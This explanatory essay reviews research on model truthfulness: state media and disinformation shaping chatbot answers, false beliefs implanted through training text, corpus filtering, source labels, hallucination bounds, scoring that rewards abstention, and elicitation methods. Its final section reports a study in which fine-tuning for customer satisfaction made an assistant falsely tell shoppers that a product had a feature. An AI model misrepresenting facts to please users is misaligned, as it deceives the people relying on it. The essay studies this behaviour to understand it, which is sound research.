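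Other state-controlled news on similar topics had a smaller effect, and so did general Chinese web text. The scripted articles also changed the model's answers in other languages, most of all in Japanese and in Chinese written with traditional characters, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

Commercial models showed the pattern we would expect from such training. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had nine people compare them. On questions about China, the evaluators judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. On other questions, the split was about even. The gap was wider in larger models. When another model judged the answers, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 73% for GPT-3.5.

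The researchers then studied 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of a language. When a country had little press freedom, models gave more favourable answers about its government in that language than in English. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the comparison with newer models and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

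We would expect these differences if models follow the majority of texts in the language of the question. But the differences could also arise because Chinese writers are more positive about China even without state control, or because fine-tuning works differently in each language. The extra pretraining shows that state media can cause such a shift, but the comparisons of commercial models don't establish what caused it in those models.

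### Learned in training or found by search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so it can be hard to tell whether a false answer came from the training text or from a retrieved page. This problem arises in the debate over the Pravda network, which Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes as about 150 websites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites are therefore not independent sources. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

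*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much lower rate. In April 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin claims. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a site in the network, usually with a warning or alongside conflicting reports. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

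Almost all of the 34 answers that cited the network were to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The authors conclude that the chatbots cited it because of gaps in the available information, not because of a deliberate campaign to influence the models. The citations are good evidence that the chatbots found these pages by search, but weaker evidence about intent, because a deliberate campaign would also succeed first on subjects with little accurate coverage.

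In a more recent test, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six popular chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reported in August 2026, in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, that the chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries shown above search results did worse. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, one question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled that June. The shelling was probably too recent to be in the models' training data, so a correct answer would have depended on search or on doubting the question.

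Li, Haider and colleagues tested the effect of retrieved text alone, without changing the models' parameters. They asked four older models which country various disputed territories belong to and supplied articles from state media. Agreement with Wikipedia, their standard of truth, fell in eight of sixteen settings and rose in two. The models' answers differed most between languages when each question came with English-language articles from the country whose language the question used. Articles from all the countries involved made the answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed least with Wikipedia.

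The clearest way to test where a commercial chatbot's false answers come from would be to ask it the same questions with search on and off. If a false answer disappears when search is off, the retrieved pages probably caused it. If it remains, the model probably learned it in training or made it up.

### When prior knowledge protects a model

What a model has already learned affects how easily it adopts a false claim. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the original model assigned to each false claim relative to the true alternative. On most of their tests, this relative probability explained about 60% of the variation in how fully the model adopted the claim. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor.

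Being well known is not enough to protect a fact. In *Layer of Truth*, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. This may be because every false version in that study was believable and contradicted little else. For example, the false claim that ice hockey players hit a ball is believable because field hockey players do, and few other facts depend on what ice hockey players hit.

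Larger models do not seem to be more resistant to false text either. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs were at least as deep in larger models, and the largest model in *Layer of Truth* gave false answers most often. Neither study tested the strongest commercial models, which may be better at detecting contradictions.

A model is least protected against false text on subjects it has learned little about. False claims about events after its training data ended were among the easiest to implant, and the model often treated them as plausible from the start. One such claim was that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Indonesia actually became a member that month.

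## Does filtering the corpus make a model more truthful?

If false text can change a model's answers, developers could try to remove it before training. They already throw away most of the web pages they collect, but their filters select text that is readable, varied and informative, which can still be false.

### What common filters select for

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much text several standard filters left in a random sample of it.

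| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these filters and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that remain after removing duplicates and text unlike a set of good examples | 2.1% |

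According to *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the good examples for DCLM-Baseline came from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and a collection of instructions with answers. A page that clearly explains a myth, such as why ostriches bury their heads in the sand, could therefore score well. Other developers use a language model to rate how educational each page is. *propella-1* (2026) labels 18 properties, including educational value, commercial bias and how quickly a page will go out of date.

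Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether one such filter favours accurate sources. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter, a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages. They used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets with good ratings for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with poor ones. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly. The ratings apply to whole outlets, so some articles from the unreliable ones were probably accurate, but a filter that tracked accuracy should still have scored the two groups differently. The scores depended much more on subject. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food.

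### When a filter changes the balance of claims

Suppose a share p of the texts on some question are right, and a filter keeps a fraction t of the right texts and f of the wrong ones. The share of right texts afterwards is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Filtering raises the share of correct texts only if it keeps a larger fraction of the correct texts than of the wrong ones. If 40 texts are right and 60 are wrong, a filter that keeps 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones leaves 12 and 6, which raises the share from 40% to 67%. A filter that keeps 2% of each leaves the share at 40% on average. Mohri and colleagues derive the same condition for when filtering helps a model that predicts by counting similar training texts. GPT-3's filter probably kept about the same fraction of reliable and unreliable news, so it would have had little effect on the balance between them.

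A filter like this can even make a model less truthful, because with fewer texts, chance errors are more likely to outnumber the right answer. Keeping 2.1% of 525 texts would leave 11, and in the earlier jury example, the right answer got the most votes in only about half the groups of that size.

Removing duplicates is more promising. In the lighthouse example, deleting the three copies of the travel guide would make the right year the most common answer again. But a filter that looks for near-identical text won't catch a myth that each writer has reworded.

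### Why unfiltered text can win

Even when filtering works, it loses the information in the discarded pages. Mohri and colleagues asked which version of a web sample would produce the best model with unlimited computing power. They trained models of several sizes on a sample of 670 million tokens and on its filtered versions, repeating the text many times. They measured the models' average loss on three other collections: ordinary web pages, educational web pages and AI-written text.

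The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample. As computation increased, the unfiltered sample went from the worst choice to the best.

One objection is that DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens of this sample, far too few for a large model. The researchers therefore tried 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than RefinedWeb had left, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

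The crossover comes later for larger samples. For a model with one billion parameters, unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, needed fewer passes. A model with 80 million parameters reached the crossover on the smallest sample but showed no sign of reaching it on the largest.

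From these results, the researchers estimate that training on the whole crawl of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on RefinedWeb once training uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. Two ways of extrapolating the trend gave similar answers, but both extend it to a corpus 24,000 times larger than any they tested. They expect filtering to remain useful as long as computing power is limited.

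These results don't measure truthfulness, since a model with a lower loss may still repeat more myths. The researchers also tested the models on school science, everyday physical tasks and social situations, with noisier but similar results, but none of these tests is designed to catch popular misconceptions.

### Junk is easier to set aside than falsehood

Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added worthless text, either random strings of letters or real web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. But 330-million-parameter models trained with added shuffled pages eventually did better than those trained without them, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original sample. Even that model was still improving when training stopped. Shuffled pages carry some information, since "France" and "Paris" still appear together. The harm from random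 strings mostly shrank as models grew.

Their explanation is that a large model can handle junk separately from ordinary text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model, which can learn several tasks without interference if it has enough capacity and the inputs for different tasks don't overlap. A shuffled page soon meets the second condition because its word order distinguishes it from a normal page. But nothing distinguishes the two before the first word, and the models trained on shuffled text lost their advantage when predicting first words.

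A false claim in a text that looks reliable does not meet the condition at any point in the text. For example, the words "The capital of France is" are the same whether the next word is "Paris" or "Copenhagen". The researchers acknowledge this exception and expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it is trained on enough texts that give it.

They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. To check, they searched for pages related to exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. For medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23. But non-experts rarely write about medical genetics, so we would expect little false text on such subjects. We would learn more about myths from the same count for ostriches or cracked knuckles.

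### Filtering at ordinary budgets

With the amount of computation researchers usually have, filtering makes models more capable. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on different corpora and gave them ten tests, including TruthfulQA.

| Training text | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
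| C4, an older filtered web corpus | 50.5 | 32.0 |
| RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 36.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline with further selection | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline, with 50% more training | 56.7 | 37.8 |

RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline give the cleanest comparison, because DCLM-Baseline is a selected part of RefinedWeb. Selection raised the average by 2.5 points but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.5. Further selection raised the TruthfulQA score, but so did training for longer.

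These are single runs, and small differences on TruthfulQA are hard to interpret. During training, the DCLM-Baseline model's average score rose from 48.7 to 55.7, while its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1 to 35.2. So filters that improve general ability don't reliably improve truthfulness, at least on this test.

The benefits of filtering also depend on how clean the text already is. Meng and colleagues applied DCLM's classifier to ClimbMix, a corpus that NVIDIA had already curated. At all five sizes, models trained on the selected text made worse predictions than models trained on the same number of randomly chosen documents.

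### Removing a subject from the corpus

Filtering can remove knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text on areas of biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the main corpus. On a test where the models could not compare the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subject, while their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same. They remained largely ignorant of the removed subject even after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about it, but they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

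A model may never learn a claim if the texts that make it are missing from the corpus. To make the model more truthful, though, a filter would have to separate false texts from true ones that use the same keywords. Filtering by terms about ostriches and sand would remove both the texts claiming that ostriches bury their heads and the articles that debunk this myth. A model trained on neither might decline to answer, which would reduce its false statements, or it might guess.

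O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. If they are right, filtering might remove a single myth, which resembles a piece of knowledge. But repeating whatever most people say is more like a tendency, so removing one myth after another might not change it.

Filtering also has to happen before the model learns the falsehood. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers taught models false capitals, then trained them further on text without the false statements. In one experiment, a model began its answer with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts before this extra training and on 146 afterwards. The extra text didn't mention those countries, so nothing in it contradicted the false answers. Training on true statements about those countries' capitals did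 suppress the false answers.

### Labelling text with its source

Developers could keep doubtful text instead of discarding it, and label every document with its source. The model could then learn how to treat each document, as in the earlier experiments on source reliability.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how labels affect what a model memorizes. They trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of information the models had stored. In one experiment, an eighth of the text was useful, and each useful fact appeared 100 times in varied wording. The rest was junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in the text. Compared with 100 appearances per fact and no junk, the models stored 20 times less useful information per parameter. The loss fell to a factor of 3 when each fact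 appeared 300 times, and to 1.3 when it appeared 1,000 times.

Adding the same special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model was given no explanation of the token, but it presumably learned that facts after the token come up again and are therefore worth storing, while facts in the junk almost never come up again.

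But the junk did not contradict the useful facts, so the experiment doesn't show that labels help a model choose between conflicting claims. Popular myths are also repeated often, like the junk in one version of the experiment, which consisted of constantly repeated biographies of only 1,000 people. The model still stored that junk, but it took up so little memory that it did no harm to the useful facts.

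Gao and colleagues tried labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the start of each document. They left the labels out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of one trained without labels on 50% more text. The effect on TruthfulQA was less consistent.

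| Model and corpus | TruthfulQA without labels | TruthfulQA with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, DCLM-Baseline | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM-Baseline | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM-Baseline | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM-Baseline | 35.2 | 35.0 |

Labels helped on all three corpora at one size and did not help at any other size. The gains are also doubtful evidence of greater truthfulness, because a model trained only on labelled text had the highest TruthfulQA score, 41.0, even though it did much worse than the others on average when tested without labels.

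Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well on the ten tests overall. The benefit therefore comes from marking which documents share a site, and the sites' names add little. The model could still be learning which sites are reliable, because a random string can identify a site as well as its name can. Gao and colleagues also consider it possible that the labels only help the model organise its knowledge, regardless of the documents' quality.

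Labels also let users ask for a particular kind of source. The labelled model answered 60.9% of questions about everyday knowledge correctly when they followed the address of a trivia site, compared with 53.6% when they followed the address of 4chan. On TruthfulQA, an invented fact-checking address raised the labelled model's score by 1.6 points and the unlabelled model's by 1.9, so this gain did not depend on training with labels.

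Other studies suggest that the type of label matters. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on text labelled with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an unlabelled model trained on 100 billion, while labels for quality or topic did not speed up learning. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), quality labels did help when they were fine-grained enough, but combining them with addresses brought no further gain. According to *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), labels improve performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones. That could limit their value for truthfulness, since most factual questions are short.

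### Rewriting text

Correcting a false text raises the share of true texts more than deleting it does. If 40 texts are right and 60 are wrong, deleting 30 of the wrong ones raises the share of right texts from 40% to 57%. Correcting those 30 instead raises it to 70%, because each correction also adds a right text.

Developers have already changed corpora in related ways. The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Meta repeated documents from the most reliable sources and how the developers of the small model phi-1.5 generated textbook-style text.

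Using one model to do all the rewriting risks inserting the same mistake into thousands of documents, whereas human writers make different mistakes, which can cancel out. If the model had learned a myth as fact, it might even change articles that debunk the myth so that they repeat it.

Rewriting can also fail to have the intended effect. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to be false, hoping that training on them would make their filtered models know even less about biology. The false papers brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that the papers taught the models enough about biology to guess better, and that inconsistent changes across documents didn't add up to a coherent false belief.

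### The missing experiment

The obvious test is to filter a pretraining corpus by factual accuracy and then measure whether a model trained on it is more truthful. No published study seems to do both.

Meng and colleagues come closest to answering this. They had Gemini 3 Flash count the false claims, reasoning steps and reasoning errors in each document. An AI agent then searched for the best way to select training text using different kinds of information. Selecting by these three counts gave the lowest loss, 0.9502, compared with 0.9518 for random selection and about 0.9504 for simpler measures such as length and variety of wording. The differences are tiny, and the agent used the three counts together, so the study can't show what removing false claims does by itself. It also measured how well models predicted text, not whether their answers were true.

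A proper test would train the same model from scratch on several versions of one corpus, all of the same size:

- a random selection;
- the output of an ordinary quality filter;
- a selection with as few false claims as possible;
- a selection with the usual number of false claims, but matched to the accurate one in subject, style and length.

False claims are probably more common in some subjects and styles than others, so a filter for accuracy would also change the mix of subjects and styles in the corpus. Without the matched version, it would be unclear whether an improvement came from removing false claims or from the change in mix.

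The researchers would count how many texts gave the right answer to each test question, and how many gave each wrong answer, before and after filtering. They would test the models before fine-tuning, at several neighbouring checkpoints, on equal numbers of myths and surprising truths. They would report refusals to answer separately. People would have to check a sample of the filter's decisions, because a language model used as the filter would keep texts that repeat any myth it classifies as true.

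The training would take a manageable amount of computing. Gao and colleagues trained their 1.6-billion-parameter model in about two days on 32 graphics processors. Checking the text would take more computing time, since just assigning a topic to every document with a small language model took about as much as the training.

Better text may not produce better answers, even if the filter works. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that filtering *fine-tuning* data to keep claims the model itself judged true led to more accurate output than keeping claims supported by reference documents.

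The counts would help explain any improvement. If a model mostly follows the majority of texts, its answers should improve on questions where filtering turned a wrong majority into a right one. If its answers also improve on questions where the balance of texts stayed the same, filtering must have had a broader effect, perhaps by making the model more likely to imitate careful authors.

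## Does fine-tuning make a model more truthful than its corpus?

Even a perfect filter would leave errors for fine-tuning to correct. People ask questions that the corpus does not answer, and before fine-tuning, a model tends to answer them anyway. Fine-tuning could reduce these errors by teaching the model new facts, making it choose better among answers it can already give, or making it decline more questions.

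These effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right, and that after fine-tuning 80% of its answers are right. It may now answer all 100 and get 80 right, or it may answer only 50 and get the same 40 right as before. Its assertions are equally truthful in both cases, but users gain new right answers only in the first.

### Why error-free text still produces errors

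*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a model must make up facts at a certain minimum rate if its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

Birthdays are a good example because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million birthday statements, all true, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next item will be new, which is to use the share of items seen exactly once. So about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that imitates the corpus would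 give dates for these people too, and it would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, N is the number of statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the corpus. With s = 0.2, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the model must err at least 18% of the time. The paper also describes a method that errs only about 20% of the time, so a calibrated model can come close to this limit.

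The unavoidable errors are about people whose birthdays the model never saw. It may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, which are used only to estimate how many it never saw. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because every capital appears many times. But repetition does not always help. Most books and articles are mentioned in several places, yet models have often invented references, perhaps because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

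The proof uses the model as a classifier. It mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

For a person missing from the corpus, the model can only give each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the mixture. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is how often a random date is wrong.

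The limit applies only to models that match their corpus. Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is not inevitable, since a model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it lacks the fact. But it would have to say so more often than the people who wrote its corpus did, so fine-tuning has to make it imitate the corpus less closely in this respect.

### Tests that reward guessing

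Developers choose between models partly by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. The table shows how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column comes from dividing the reported figures.

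| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |

o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on the usual score, although it makes almost four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more questions right. So it had scored lower because it abstained, not because it knew less. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the answers it added were right, which suggests that it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

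A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining costs nothing, an answer that is right with probability p earns on average

p − L(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A model should then answer when it is more than 50% sure if L = 1, 75% if L = 3 and 90% if L = 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust.

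One experiment tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. GPT-5's score would fall on an ordinary test, which counts only right answers, but with a penalty of one point per wrong answer it rises from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty in the prompt, without the safeguard, raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18. Without the safeguard, though, the models still guessed too much. When the prompt set the penalty at three or nine points, all four models tested scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

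### Rewarding "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, put the penalty into the training itself. Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A second model compares each answer with a reference answer. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.
3. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

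Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. If two of eight answers are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know", the average reward is −0.25. Abstaining earns more than that average, so it becomes more likely. If abstentions also earned −1, the average would be −0.5, and both abstentions and wrong answers would become less likely.

The researchers trained on one set of questions and tested on four. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B with no documents in the prompt.

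| Fine-tuning | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| On reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Rewards, with abstentions counted as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Rewards, with abstentions at 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

If abstentions are scored as 0, the model became much more truthful without getting more questions right. It stopped giving most of its wrong answers and kept nearly all of its right ones. Of the answers it still gave, 60% were right, compared with about 38% if it had withheld the same number at random. The model must therefore have had some information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, and fine-tuning taught it to use that information.

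When the prompt included retrieved documents, right answers increased from 37.7% to 44.4%, and wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. The documents gave the model another source of facts, so the increase in right answers probably reflects better use of the documents.

Training on reference answers made the model less truthful, although the answers were correct. Wei and colleagues think this taught the model to answer questions beyond its knowledge. Replacing these answers with "I don't know" can make a model abstain too often. In one comparison, they did this for every question that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. The resulting model abstained on 91% of a set of school maths problems, although the original had solved 83% of them. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 85%.

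This kind of training works less well against popular myths. If all eight answers repeat the same myth, they all earn the average reward of −1, so comparing them doesn't change the model. Training on other questions could still make the model less likely to assert myths. But the method relies mainly on differences among the model's answers, and an error that is common in the corpus tends to produce the same answer every time.

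### Learning more than the labels contain

Fine-tuning on imperfect labels can produce a model that is more accurate than the labels. In 2023, OpenAI researchers called this weak-to-strong generalisation. They fine-tuned a strong model on a weaker model's labels, including the wrong ones, and compared the two models on new examples. The strong model was usually more accurate than the weak one, but less accurate than a copy trained on correct labels. The weak model stood in for people who may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do.

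The procedure assumes that the strong model can already do the task better than its teacher, and that the labels only have to show which task it is. If the labels are right 70% of the time and the errors are scattered at random, "give the true answer" is the simplest rule that fits most of the labels, and a student that adopts it will be more accurate than they are. But if the teacher always gets questions with a double negative wrong, a capable student can learn that pattern too. As in pretraining, predictable errors do more harm than random ones.

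Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without outside labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. The score of a set of labels is

U = α Σ log P(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others. On its own, it would reward calling every claim true, which is easy to predict, so the second part penalises contradictions such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled true.

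No computer could check every possible set of labels, so the method searches step by step:

1. Start with a few claims, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another claim, show the model the claims labelled so far, and add the label that the model finds more likely.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
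5. Fine-tune the model on the labels that result.

Step 4 lets the search recover from a poor start. The method can also relabel earlier claims, so the initial random labels do not have to be right.

On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 70B did about as well after training on its own labels as after training on the correct ones. The 8-billion-parameter version did somewhat worse. Because the labels came from the model, the procedure added no outside facts. Yet the pretrained models often did no better than guessing when prompted for a judgement without examples. The gain must have come from drawing out distinctions the models could already make.

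This result is surprising because TruthfulQA tests common myths. Labels based on what most people believe would also be largely consistent and predictable, but they would score badly. However, the result may simply reflect the clues in wording described earlier, which could also make a set of labels coherent, or Llama 3's corpus may have included the questions and their answers. A better test would use claims with balanced wording, written after the model was trained.

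The method can be more accurate than human labelers. It reached 80% accuracy at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, the same as training on correct labels, while people were right about 60% of the time. It fails when the examples give the model no hint of the intended concept. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance.

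*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Many ways of answering new questions are consistent with a few correct labels, so a large model can fit those labels and still get everything else wrong. Favouring coherence narrows the choice to answers that the pretrained model assigns high probability as a set, which are also the answers with the shortest description given what it has learned. If the theory is right, these methods favour answers that the corpus made probable. They can remove scattered mistakes, but they have no independent way to reject a false system of beliefs that the model rates as probable as the truth.

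Later tests were less favourable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) argues that the usual datasets make the task too easy. It introduces harder ones in which some other feature stood out more than truth, true and false examples were unevenly mixed, or the model could not give a well-defined answer to some questions. It tests methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of improving on hard ones. None performed reliably on any of these challenges, and combining methods only partly helped. The first challenge matters most for popular myths, because common belief may well stand out more than truth.

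### Training on what the model already believes

If fine-tuning mostly draws out existing knowledge, verified facts may not be the best training data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tested this with longer texts, such as biographies. The best procedure had five steps:

1. Ask the model for ten biographies of each person in the training set.
2. Have another model split them into single claims.
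3. Run each claim through the original model and keep it only if a probe on the activations rates it as true.
4. Join the remaining claims into a new text, or write a refusal if none remain.
5. Fine-tune the original model on these texts.

The probe needs some outside information, because the researchers trained it on claims about 250 other people that a program had checked against Wikipedia. They compared this procedure with training on Wikipedia itself and with other ways of choosing among the model's own claims. All the training texts about a person contained the same number of claims, so no method could score better just by producing shorter texts. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on new people.

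| Fine-tuning data | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, claims the probe rated true | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own claims, supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own claims, rated true by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

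Random selection raised the figure from 30% to 53%, so much of the improvement came from writing less and refusing more often. The probe's choice of claims added another 23 points.

The claims selected by the probe were less accurate than those checked against Wikipedia, but they better reflected what the model knew. Wikipedia contains facts that the model never learned, and training on those facts may teach it to state details whether or not it knows them. In support of this explanation, the probe's advantage was generally largest for people and subjects that seldom appear in web text, and the claims that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed.

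Fine-tuning also reduced the number of supported claims. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 19 per biography before fine-tuning and 8 afterwards, not counting refusals. Unsupported claims fell from about 44 to 2 or 3, which makes this a good tradeoff for most uses.

Training the same model on its own probe-selected summaries of books and films also made its biographies more accurate. After this training, 68.6% of its biographical claims were supported, although it refused to write 44.5% of the biographies. Film plots contain almost no facts about the lives of the people in the test, so the model can't have learned those facts from them and must have become more selective about what it wrote.

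### When approval and truth come apart

Developers also fine-tune models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. This can make the language model repeat fewer myths if the raters know the myths are false. If the raters can't check an answer, they may reward it merely because it pleases them.

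Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case in which the raters could not check the assistant's claims. In a simulated shop, an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer wants a certain feature but sees only the prices, while the assistant also sees some or all of the product details. These details showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left this unclear. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after fine-tuning for immediate customer satisfaction.

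| Product details | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases were equally common, the details would support 73% of the assistant's positive claims before this training and 39% afterwards. Meanwhile, the share of its responses that got the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%.

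Ignorance can't explain the false claims about products that lacked the feature, because the details were in the prompt. To compare the model's claims with its beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked it separately, as a multiple-choice question, whether each product had the feature. They took the probability of its answer as its belief, p, and recorded what it told the customer as y, with 1 for "has the feature" and 0 for "lacks it". Their "Bullshit Index" is

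1 − |correlation between p and y|.

The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if they have no connection. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. After fine-tuning, the index rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it knew about the products, and had mostly not become confused about them. This conclusion assumes that the model's multiple-choice answers reflect its beliefs, but fine-tuning could have changed those answers too.

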